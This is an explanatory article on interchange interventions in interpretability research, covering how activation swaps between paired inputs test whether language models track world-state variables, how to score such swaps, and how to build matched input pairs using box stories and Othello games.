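# Interchange interventions that transplant world-state variables between inputs

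## What a state transplant tests

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on two inputs, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. A state transplant uses this method to test whether a language model keeps an internal record of the situation a text describes, such as where an object is or what a character believes, and whether the model's predictions depend on that record.

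### How a transformer predicts the next token

A sequence model takes a series of items and predicts the next one. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The items can also be moves in a board game.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each layer does two things to it. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI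 from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention has made its addition. This running total is the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information that layer 5 writes is still there for layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It does so at every position, though only the prediction at the last one matters for continuing the text.

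In models that predict the next token, attention gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions. If two texts first differ at the ninth token, their activations at the first eight positions are identical, so copying those activations from one run to the other changes nothing.

Given the short story "Ana has a chest and a drawer. She puts the key in the chest and goes to lunch. The key is in the", a competent model predicts "chest". The location of the key is a world-state variable, a fact about the described world that can take several values, here "chest" and "drawer". Its value depends on the situation, not on the wording, so "She takes the key out of the drawer and locks it in the chest" gives it the same value even though that sentence also mentions the drawer.

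The correct answer alone does not show that the model tracks the key, because a model that repeated the last container mentioned would also give it. The more interesting hypothesis is that some part of the residual stream differs depending on whether the key is in the chest or the drawer, and that later layers compute the answer from that part.

### Why a probe does not settle it

The obvious way to look for such a record is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable's value from an activation. One collects activations from many key stories, labels each with the true location, fits the classifier (usually a linear one) and tests it on stories it has not seen. High accuracy means that the location can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information.

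A probe can read a value that has no effect on a network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes an example small enough to check by hand, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit reads i + j without error, but swapping that unit's value between inputs reveals that it has no effect. On (1, 2, 3), the unit holds 3. Replacing this with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6.

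A probe can predict a variable from a large network's activations even if the network doesn't use that variable. Barez and colleagues mention two possible reasons: the information may be left over from earlier processing and not read by any later layer, or the probe may pick up a feature that merely correlates with the target. A sufficiently flexible probe may even compute the answer itself from other information in the activation. In the key story, the word "chest" is in the text, so the activation at that word will carry the word's identity whether or not the model has linked it to the key.

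*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a related objection to studies that decode facts about the real world, such as the locations of cities, from language models. It repeats four published decoding results with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The accuracy these embeddings reach requires no processing of context, so it cannot be evidence of an internal map. The objection applies less to the key, whose location differs from story to story and so cannot be stored in a fixed vector for "key", but it is still a good reason to distrust decoding accuracy on its own.

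*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training where it chose the right name less often than chance. A direction in the model's activations linearly encoded whether a name had appeared before, which made it a plausible cause of the errors. If it had caused them, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.7% with half of the direction subtracted, and to 23.0% with four times the direction subtracted, so the direction was not the source of the errors.

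Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, noted that early work had largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. The field has since become stricter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal experiments then have to confirm. Probes still work well when the only aim is detection, such as flagging a suspicious internal state. But to find out whether the model acts on the location of the key, one has to change the record and see what happens.

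### One transplant, step by step

A transplant needs two stories and a site, the place in the model where the swap happens. The base story is the one above, with the key in the chest. The source story is the same except that Ana puts the key in the drawer. Suppose the site is the residual stream at layer 20, at the word "key" in the last sentence. That token is the same in both stories, so any difference between the two vectors at the site comes from information from the earlier text.

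1. Run the model on the source story and save the activation at the site.
2. Run the model on the base story and confirm that it predicts "chest".
3. Run the base story again, and when the computation reaches the site, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and read the new prediction.

In the base text, the key still goes into the chest. The swap can change only the activations it replaces and those computed from them. If the model now predicts "drawer", the transplanted vector caused the change.

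Lincroft and colleagues give a real example that uses a fact about the world instead of a story. Their base text is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". When they copy in the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris".

Results are seldom so clean, because the model outputs probabilities over many possible words. Arora and Wu's tutorial *Interchange Intervention* (2023) performs swaps on GPT-2, a small open model, using "The capital of Spain is" as the base prompt and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. Before any swap, GPT-2 gives "Madrid" a probability of only 10.5% in the base run and "Rome" only 15.7% in the source run. The relevant measure is how the probabilities of the two candidates change relative to each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation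 patching* that the output after a swap typically lies between the outputs of the two untouched runs.

Three things can happen to the key.

**The prediction follows the source's state.** If the model predicts "drawer", the site carries information that is enough, in this context, to change the answer, and later layers use it. A probe cannot show this. But the copied information could be the location of the key, or just the word "drawer" on its way to the output. A better design would give different outputs in these two cases. For example, if a network adds the first two numbers and then the third, transplanting the partial sum from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is neither the base answer, 6, nor the source answer, 15. The network can only get 12 by combining the transplanted sum with the third number in the base input. Similarly, the drawer in the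 key story could be blue in the base version and green in the source version, and the question could ask for the colour of the container that holds the key. Transplanting the location alone should then produce "blue".

**The prediction stays with the base.** If the model still predicts "chest", the site may not hold the location, or may hold it without anything downstream depending on it, as in the adding network with the idle unit. The model may also store the location in two places and need both to change before the answer does. Or it may have backup components, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as doing little until a swap or deletion disturbs the component that normally does the work, and then taking over. In one study these made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, but an experimenter who expected a complete reversal could easily dismiss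 the site. A failed swap is therefore evidence against that one site, but only weak evidence that the model doesn't store the location anywhere.

**The prediction breaks.** The model predicts neither container, or its answer changes when the hypothesis says it should not. One cause is that a swap can put the network into a condition that no ordinary input would produce. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Its network should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true, and it gets all four possible inputs right. It has two internal units, and it outputs "true" when they sum to more than 1. With both inputs true, the units hold 0.50 and 0.55. With only the first input true, the first unit holds 0.45. If the first unit stands for the first input, which is true in both runs, then moving the 0.45 into the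 run where both inputs are true should make no difference. But 0.45 + 0.55 is exactly 1, so the output flips to "false". No real input produces that pair of values. The hypothesis is wrong, despite the network's correct outputs, because the first unit also carries a little information about the second input.

### Where the method came from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was one of two papers from April 2020 that brought swaps between inputs into the study of language models. It examined gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. To find which neurons carry this effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the text but set individual neurons to the values they take when the word is "man". They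 ran a similar experiment on attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, and found that changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of changing them all.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, gave the interchange intervention its name. They started from an explicit algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another: find the relation between the two words that differ, and reverse it if the sentence contains "not". They then tested whether BERT, a transformer that processes text in both directions at once, stores that relation and uses it in the same way. About 7 million swaps at a single site, one for every pair of examples, turned up groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which the model matched the algorithm on every swap. Random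 effects would almost never produce groups that large. Still, the largest covers less than 4% of the 2,678 examples, and the title's "partially" is fair. (The search was not exhaustive, so larger groups may exist.)

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues that contains the adding network tied the method to a formal theory of when an algorithm counts as a correct simplified description of a network. It also compared probes with swaps on a BERT model, using a harder set of sentence pairs. For the relation between two noun phrases, probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, while swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

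The terminology is not standardized. "Activation patching" is the wider family of methods that overwrite activations during a run, but some authors use it interchangeably with "interchange intervention". The base run is also called the "destination" or "target".

### The question about world models

None of those early papers concerned the state of a described situation. Li, Nye and Andreas soon applied the idea to the contents of beakers, which connected it to the debate over world models. That debate is about whether language models only continue text according to statistical associations between words, or whether they come to represent the things the text is about as they learn to continue it. A transplant can test part of this dispute by checking whether the prediction depends on an internal variable that stands for a particular fact, so that changing the variable alone changes the answer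 accordingly. A positive result for the key covers only that case, and the model could still lose track once there are ten objects, or once somebody moves the key out of Ana's sight.

The source run ties the test to the model's own representations, because a transplant inserts values that the model computed for another text. Steering has no source run, and the experimenter instead adds or removes a chosen direction.

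A state transplant requires access to a model's activations in the middle of a run. Chat windows and ordinary commercial interfaces return only text and perhaps some probabilities, so only the company that holds a closed model's weights, or someone it gives access, can run the experiment on that model. Outside researchers work instead with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or with small models that they train themselves on games and artificial stories. They no longer need a laboratory's hardware to study large open models, because the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service behind PatchLens, runs them remotely and accepts interventions. Researchers have nearly ideal experimental control over these models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure every variable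 exactly, let alone set it.

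## Stating the hypothesis and scoring the swap

"The model tracks the boxes" is too vague for a transplant to refute. It doesn't specify which facts the model records, what values they can take or how the answer depends on them, so almost any change after a swap would fit. The claim should instead be written as a causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables, a list of possible values for each, and a rule that computes each variable from the others. Anyone can then change one variable and run the algorithm by hand to work out what the answer should be.

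### From a claim to a causal model

Take stories of the form "Box 1 holds the key. Box 2 holds the coin. Box 2 holds the". A causal model for them needs four variables besides the text itself:

- C1, the contents of box 1 (any object in the stories)
- C2, the contents of box 2 (likewise)
- Q, the number of the box in the last sentence (1 or 2)
- A, the answer (an object)

The text determines C1, C2 and Q. The answer A is C1 if Q = 1 and C2 if Q = 2. A rival model, in which the answer is the last object named, also gives "coin" for this story, but its answer doesn't depend on the box number.

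To intervene on a causal model, one fixes a variable at some value, ignores the rule that would normally set it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. In an interchange intervention, the value comes from another input. Let H be the causal model, b the base input and s the source input, and let X(s) be the value that the variable X takes when H runs on s. The output after the swap is then

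H(b; X ← X(s)).

With the story above as the base and "Box 1 holds the ring. Box 2 holds the cup. Box 1 holds the" as the source, the predictions are:

| Run | C1 | C2 | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | key | coin | 2 | coin |
| Source, no swap | ring | cup | 1 | ring |
| Base with C1 from the source | ring | coin | 2 | coin |
| Base with C2 from the source | key | cup | 2 | cup |
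| Base with Q from the source | key | coin | 1 | key |
| Base with A from the source | key | coin | 2 | ring |

The last four rows list four different predicted answers, so one pair of stories can distinguish four hypotheses about what a site holds. If the answer becomes "cup", the site behaves like the contents of box 2. If it becomes "key", the site behaves like the box number, and the network has looked up the other box in the base story. "Ring" means the swap carried over the finished answer. "Coin" is ambiguous because it is the right prediction for C1 but also the answer if the swap does nothing.

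### The matching swap in the network

An alignment assigns each variable in the causal model a site in the network. The site for C2 might be the residual stream at layer 12, at the object word in the second sentence. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let the token position depend on the input, since the same word can come at different positions in texts of different lengths.

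The experimenter also has to know which value an activation stands for. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, determine this value from the input that produced the activation. The activation at C2's site in the source story counts as "cup" because C2 is "cup" when the causal model runs on that story. If two stories produce the same activation at that site but have different contents in box 2, the activation gets two conflicting labels and the alignment is wrong.

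Activations with the same label must have the same effect, which *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats as a prerequisite for a valid abstraction. An activation labeled "cup" should have the same effect whether it is taken from "Box 2 holds the cup" or "Somebody left the cup in box 2". In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) give an example in which 99 people vote on a petition, which passes with more than 49 yes votes. Their simpler model keeps only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. This simplification works because fixing the first group's total at 20 has the same effect on the outcome whichever 20 people vote yes.

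If N is the network and S is the site aligned with X, the hypothesis predicts for every pair that

N(b; S ← S(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s)).

The experimenter swaps activations in the network and reads its output, then swaps the corresponding values in the causal model and works out the answer. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two results always agree.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

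Trained networks seldom agree with a simple causal model on every swap, so researchers report how often they do. For n pairs of inputs, interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; S ← S(sᵢ)) = H(bᵢ; X ← X(sᵢ))],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not.

Papers define agreement differently. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) requires the predicted token to be the network's most likely output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) counts a swap as successful if the network then gives the source's answer a higher probability than the base's. The second criterion is more lenient. Suppose the source's answer is "cup" and the base's is "coin", and after the swap the network gives "box" a probability of 40%, "cup" 30% and "coin" 20%. The swap meets the second criterion but not the first, because "box" is the most likely output.

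The score also depends on the choice of inputs. Mueller and colleagues discard every example in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly, since a failed swap means little if the network could not do the task. The score then describes only the cases that the network gets right. If the base and source are always the same input, every swap leaves the network unchanged, and Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA is then ordinary accuracy.

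### When doing nothing scores 40%

Suppose an experimenter tests a site for C2 on 100 pairs, and in 40 of them the predicted answer is the same as the correct answer to the base story. This happens when the question is about box 1, or when box 2 holds the same object in both stories. If the network answers the base stories correctly, it scores 40% without any swap. A swap at a site that has nothing to do with boxes will score about the same.

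Two sites can have the same IIA but fail on different kinds of pairs. Suppose two other sites both score 70%. Swaps at the first give the predicted answer on all 40 uninformative pairs and 30 of the 60 informative ones. Swaps at the second give it on 30 of the uninformative pairs and 40 of the informative ones. The second site changes the answer as predicted more often (67% of informative pairs against 50%), but it also changes ten answers that should have stayed the same.

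The simplest repair is to keep only informative pairs, for which the floor from doing nothing is zero. If the others stay in, the experimenter should report the unpatched score next to the patched one, or rescale:

normalised IIA = (IIA − floor) / (1 − floor).

Both sites then score (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.50. Rescaling removes the unearned points but does not distinguish the sites, so it is better to report the two kinds of pair separately.

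Pairs whose answer should not change show whether a swap alters more than it should. Mueller and colleagues include them in a task about cities, where the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so swapping the country should not change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of". Copying the whole vector, which carries all the attributes, scored an average of 45% to 53% across layers in the open-weight models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of the vector to copy, averaged 57% to 75%.

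An unmodified network's score is sometimes too low a baseline. In the same benchmark's addition task, the variable is the carry, the 1 that moves from the ones column to the tens. Half of the input pairs are random, and in about half of those the swap should make no difference. The other pairs always require a change. An unmodified network would therefore score about 25%, but a swap that set the carry to 0 or 1 at random would score about 50%. DAS reached 65% at its best layer in Llama-3.1, which Mueller and colleagues see as only a faint sign of success. They describe Gemma-2's scores, which averaged 29% to 33% depending on the method, as at chance. They suggest that the networks may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot isolate.

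### Measuring how far the answer moves

IIA also discards the size of the change. Partial effects show up in the log odds of one token over another, which are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They equal the difference between the tokens' logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the log odds of "cup" over "coin" are −4 in the base run, which makes "coin" about 55 times as likely, and +4 in a run where the base story is edited to put "cup" in box 2. If one swap brings the log odds to +1 and another to −1, the first counts as a success under IIA and the second as a failure. But the swaps produce 5/8 and 3/8 of the full change of 8, which is a much smaller contrast.

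Tanyel and Ayvaz scale effects the same way. In their tasks the predicted answer is always the source input's answer, so the full distance is the change in log odds from replacing the whole input. They also compare each partial swap with one that copies the entire activation at the same site, because the full swap involves no training and can transfer only what the network computed there.

A share above 1 means the swap overshot, which is no better than a share of 1. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, copying the whole final activation moved the answer by exactly the full distance. Copying it along a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far, largely because the direction's training had rewarded bigger effects. If both swaps flip the answer on every pair, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% for both and doesn't show the overshoot.

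For some tasks, the correct output is a set. In a board game, changing the colour of one disc may make some moves illegal and others legal, while most stay as they were. Suppose the base position has ten legal moves, and the swap should remove two of them and add one. Even if the swap has no effect on the network's output, eight of its ten predicted moves are still legal, so checking only the top-ranked move will usually show a success. Counting errors over the whole set is more informative. Without the swap, the network's output has three errors (it includes two illegal moves and omits one legal move), and a successful swap should bring this close to zero.

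Chang and colleagues compare the full probability distributions before and after a swap. One measure they use is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no output in common. It measures only how much the distribution changed, so it has to be paired with a prediction about which outputs should become more likely.

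### Predicting an answer that neither input gives

A swap is most convincing when the hypothesis predicts an answer that the network gives for neither input on its own, like the 12 from the adding network, or "cup" and "key" in the table. Matching the source's answer is much weaker evidence, because swaps at some sites always produce it. For example, only a fixed conversion to token probabilities follows the last layer, so copying the whole final activation at the last position reproduces the source's output whatever algorithm the network uses. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues shows the difference on multiple-choice science questions, with one variable for the answer letter and another for the position of the correct option in the list. Swapping the letter should produce the source's own answer, while swapping the position should produce the letter at the source's position in the *base*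 question, which can differ from the network's ordinary answers to both questions. In Llama-3.1, copying the whole vector at the best layer scored 100% for the letter but 72% for the position.

The addition task has the same design. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the ordinary answers are 42 and 77. The base sum carries a 1 and the source sum does not, so if the hypothesis is right, transplanting the source's carry into the base should give 32, which is not the correct answer to either sum.

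*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a task in which the language model Alpaca says whether a price lies within a bracket. In the base input, $1.50 is too low for the bracket from $2.50 to $7.50. In the source input, $9.50 is too high for the bracket from $3.50 to $8.50. Both answers are "No". If the swapped variable is whether the price exceeds the lower limit, the base run receives "true" from the source. Since $1.50 is also below the base's upper limit, the predicted answer is "Yes". Neither input gives that answer on its own, but the task has only two possible answers, so a network that the swap had merely disrupted could still often answer "Yes", while it would be less likely to produce "Cup" or "32" by accident.

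Another way to get a new answer is to change the vocabulary between the two inputs. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) takes activations from source prompts whose labels are "true" and "false" and inserts them into base prompts with other labels, such as "dog" and "cat". The predicted output is the source's judgement expressed in the base's labels. The study chooses pairs for which this prediction always differs from the base's original output. For comparison, it repeats the swap with "true" and "false" in both prompts. If the swap succeeds at a layer only in this easier version, that layer may be carrying the answer word instead of the judgement.

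### What a high score supports

Suppose swaps of C2 reach 95% on informative pairs, and most of the predicted answers are the answer to neither input. This is good evidence that, in stories like the ones tested, the site carries the contents of box 2 and later layers use them as the causal model describes. As Chang and colleagues note, it does not prove an exact abstraction.

One reason is that IIA compares only final outputs. Exact abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, also requires the intermediate variables to match. After a swap of C2, the site for C1 should still hold "key" and the site for A should hold "cup". A network could produce the right word in some other way and still score 100%.

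An experiment on a language model tests only a sample of the possible swaps. Two-box stories with 100 possible objects, never the same one in both boxes, allow 19,800 inputs and about 392 million pairs of a base and a source, even with the wording fixed. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues can check every swap by computer in a small network they build by hand, which compares two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four places, it has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source and 531,441 of a base and two sources.

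A complete set of swaps would test what Lorenz and Tull call *interchange abstraction*, in which the two models agree for every input and every combination of variables, including several swapped at once from different sources. *Constructive abstraction* is stronger because it also requires the models to agree when somebody sets the aligned parts of the network to values that no input produces. The weaker relation may be enough for studying what a network does with real text, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on activations that an experimenter invents, for instance by adding a large vector.

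IIA is one of several ways to measure approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues show that any such measure depends on how one compares outputs, which interventions one samples and how one summarises the results. IIA takes an average, which they contrast with an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues to use the largest disagreement. Under that proposal, a single bad failure in 100 swaps would determine the score. An average also doesn't show where the failures are. An IIA of 90% could come from occasional errors everywhere or from complete failure whenever box 1 is empty, and the second would call for a different causal model. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every swap agrees with the causal model.

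Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what such results let us conclude about the algorithm inside a system. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, perhaps after its activations are re-described, for example by a rotation. They accept this definition even though almost any network would implement almost any algorithm if there were no limit on the re-description. When the match is imperfect, we could always write a messier algorithm that includes the exceptions. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exceptions as errors. For example, if the network answers "coin" when box 2 holds the cup, we can say that it misrepresents the box.

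They also separate implementation from explanation, since a good explanation should usually predict behaviour in new cases. Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two results are the same. If the child uses this general method and can distinguish up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original test revealed a narrower skill. A causal model of the boxes can be tested in the same way, using stories with new objects or new wording.

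## Building input pairs that differ in one state variable

Experimenters build pairs in which the base and the source differ in the variable under test and agree on as much else as possible. A causal model gives a prediction for any two inputs, but most pairs make poor tests. Suppose the base is "Box 1 holds the key. Box 2 holds the coin. Box 2 holds the" and the source is a paragraph from a novel. Nearly every activation will differ between the two runs, so if a swap changes the answer, experimenters can't tell which difference caused the change.

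### One word is not one fact

The easiest way to build a pair is to change one word, but one word can change several facts. If Ana puts the key, the coin and the ring in the chest, replacing "chest" with "drawer" moves all three objects.

A small edit can also make the rest of the text inconsistent. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a flood story in which somebody opens a gate and releases the water. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense, so changing this one fact means rewriting what follows.

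Changing a single fact sometimes takes two edits, even in a very short text. In one story from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben". Changing whose painting Carol saw requires swapping both names in the last sentence.

Whether two inputs differ in one variable depends on how the causal model defines its variables. "Ana moves the key to box 2" and "Ana moves the key to box 3" differ in one variable if the model has a variable for the key's location. If it instead has a variable for each box's contents, they differ in two, because box 2 loses the key and box 3 gains it. The experimenter therefore has to compare the value of every variable in the two inputs rather than count the words that differ.

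### The procedure

1. **Fix the variable and its two values.** For example, box 2 holds the coin in the base and the cup in the source. Otherwise almost any change in the answer can pass for a success.

2. **Hold every other variable equal.** If a second variable also differs, it may be the one that changes the answer. This includes variables that are easy to overlook, such as whose turn it is in a game. The chess network Leela receives each piece labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, so a change of turn relabels the whole board. Addition shows how much care this step can take. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, built pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column. The digit just before that column stays the same in the answer, and so does the carry out of it. The sums 1234 + 2344 = 3578 and 1239 + 2349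 = 3588 meet these conditions. The ones digits add up to 8 in the first sum and 18 in the second, so both answers end in 8, but only the second sum carries a 1 into the tens column.

3. **Align the tokens.** Both texts should have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. If the source has an extra token near the start, copying position 12 into position 12 may put the activation of "holds" where the base has "the". Whether two texts have equal length depends on the tokenizer. Changing 7 to 17 adds a token in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which split numbers into digits, but not in Llama-3.1. For a task about people, Mueller and colleagues used only first names that form a single token in every model they tested. Alignment is much harder when the model writes part of the text itself. Dalton also tried to match worked solutions that the model had written freely, and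 found a clear starting point for the chosen column in both members of only 15 pairs out of 128.

4. **Make the predicted outputs differ.** Otherwise a swap that does nothing will pass. The prediction should also be specific. Dalton counted a swap as a success only if it produced the complete answer that the changed carry implies. In one version of the model, learned swaps met this standard on 1.6% of 64 new pairs. On 37.5% of them, the swap changed some digit that should have stayed the same, so counting every changed answer as a success would have given a far better score.

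5. **Keep only pairs that the model answers correctly without a swap.** If the model gets the source wrong, its activations there may not stand for the value that the causal model assigns to them. Checking the base alone is not enough, because a small edit can make the task much harder. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered every one of Mueller and colleagues' simple questions about the colours of objects when the options were labelled A to D. When they relabelled the options with random letters, accuracy fell to 52%.

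6. **Hold out pairs for testing.** A method that learns what to swap can fit the peculiarities of the pairs it trains on, and so can a plain search over layers. Dalton tried swaps at 31 layer boundaries, with three lengths of text at each, on 16 problems. The selected setting had an average effect close to zero on 64 new pairs and never produced the complete predicted answer.

The pairs that survive filtering may not be typical. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. They found weaker effects on puzzles without this feature, so their averages partly reflect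 the filter.

The held-out pairs should not just recombine words from the training pairs. If "coin" and "cup" appear in both sets, a learned swap could succeed by moving those two words instead of the contents of box 2. Mueller and colleagues divided their sentence templates, names, objects and places into four disjoint groups, so a test sentence about people shares none of these with the training sentences. Steele and colleagues kept test items separate but drew them from the same few templates, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

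An experimenter who uses some pairs to choose among several trained swaps needs a third set for the final score. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing and 64 for testing, and balanced swaps that add a carry with swaps that remove one. If every pair required adding a carry, a swap that always adds one would score perfectly.

### An Othello pair, disc by disc

Othello is useful for building pairs because its rules determine every consequence of a change. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A player without a legal move passes.

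Suppose a model receives a game as a list of moves, one token per move, and has to predict a legal next move. The list doesn't contain the colour of any disc, so the colour of the disc on e5 is a state variable that the model would have to work out.

The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5, and Black moves first. Games A and B contain the same four moves, but White's two moves come in the opposite order:

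| Move | Game A | Discs that flip | Game B | Discs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | f5 | e5 | f5 | e5 |
| 2, White | f4 | e4 | f6 | e5 |
| 3, Black | d3 | d4, e4 | d3 | d4 |
| 4, White | f6 | f5 | f4 | f5 |

After two moves, the lists differ in one token, but the boards differ on four squares (e4, e5, f4 and f6). After four moves, the lists differ in two tokens, but the boards differ only on e5. The relevant part of each board is below, with B for a black disc, W for a white one and a dot for an empty square.

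```
   Game A               Game B
   c d e f g            c d e f g
3  . B . . .         3  . B . . .
4  . B B W .         4  . B B W .
5  . B B W .         5  . B W W .
6  . . . W .         6  . . . W .
```

Black may now play g3, g4, g5, g6 or g7 in game A, and e6, g4, g5, g6 or g7 in game B. The boards differ in one disc, but the last token also differs, f6 in game A and f4 in game B. The model predicts the next move at the last token, so an activation copied from there would carry the identity of the last move as well as any record of the board. If the prediction changed, either could be the reason.

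The remedy is to add the same move to both games. Black can play g4 in each, which flips f4 and nothing else:

```
   Game A               Game B
   c d e f g            c d e f g
3  . B . . .         3  . B . . .
4  . B B B B         4  . B B B B
5  . B B W .         5  . B W W .
6  . . . W .         6  . . . W .
```

The boards still differ only on e5, and both games now end with the same token. In game A, White's legal moves are c2, c3, c5, f3 and h3. In game B, White can also play e3 and g3, because the white disc on e5 lets White trap e4 from e3 and f4 from g3. With game A as the base and game B as the source, transplanting the colour of e5 should therefore add exactly e3 and g3 to the legal moves, and swapping the base and source should remove only those two.

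Two games of equal length can differ in the colour of a single disc, as A and B do, but they cannot differ only in whether one square is occupied. The board starts with four discs, each move adds one, and flipping changes only colours, so there are always n + 4 discs after n moves. If only one square differed in occupancy, one board would have an extra disc. Any difference in occupancy between equal-length games must therefore involve at least two squares.

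This argument can fail if a player passes. If the transcript records a pass as a token, two lists of equal length can produce boards with different numbers of discs. If it leaves passes out, the disc counts still match, but an extra pass in one game changes whose turn it is.

### Null pairs

Games A and B still differ in the order of White's first two moves. If the model encodes that order, a full copy of the last activation will transfer it along with the colour of e5. A null pair, whose two inputs differ on the surface but have the same state, can show whether this matters, because the hypothesis predicts that the swap changes nothing.

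The games d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 reach the same board through different move orders. In both, White's move to c3 turns d4 white, and Black's next move turns it black again. Both games end with black discs on c4, d3, d4, e4 and d5 and white discs on c3 and e5. Their last tokens differ, but White can play e3 next in both games, which makes the last tokens match and keeps the boards identical.

A swap between these two games should leave the set of legal moves unchanged. If the predictions shift, the swap has transferred something about the history of the game or disturbed the model in some other way. The size of that shift is a baseline for the e5 pair. If a swap between identical boards changes just as many moves, the addition of e3 and g3 in the e5 swap means little.

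To build a null pair from text, an experimenter can describe the same situation in different words or in a different order. Such a pair is null only with respect to a particular hypothesis. Reversing the order of the sentences "Box 1 holds the key" and "Box 2 holds the coin" changes which object comes first but not what either box holds. If an interchange between the two versions changes the answer, the model may be using sentence order.

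Copying activations from a run on the same input is an even simpler control. This necessarily changes nothing within one model, but it is informative when the activations are copied between two versions of a model, as in some of Dalton's experiments, because any effect must then come from copying between versions rather than from the carry.

### Position, name or value

Stories allow more kinds of edits than game transcripts do. In one simple design, the two stories differ only in the last event. After "Box 1 holds the key. Box 2 is empty", the base story can continue with "Ana puts the coin in box 2" and the source story with "Ana puts the cup in box 2". The two runs are identical up to the word "coin" or "cup", so any difference in the model's record of box 2 must arise at that word or later.

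In this design, the new content of box 2 is also the last object mentioned, so the swap may move "the most recent object" instead of the content of box 2. Adding the same final event to both stories, such as "Ben puts the ring in box 3", distinguishes these possibilities because the last object mentioned is then the same in both.

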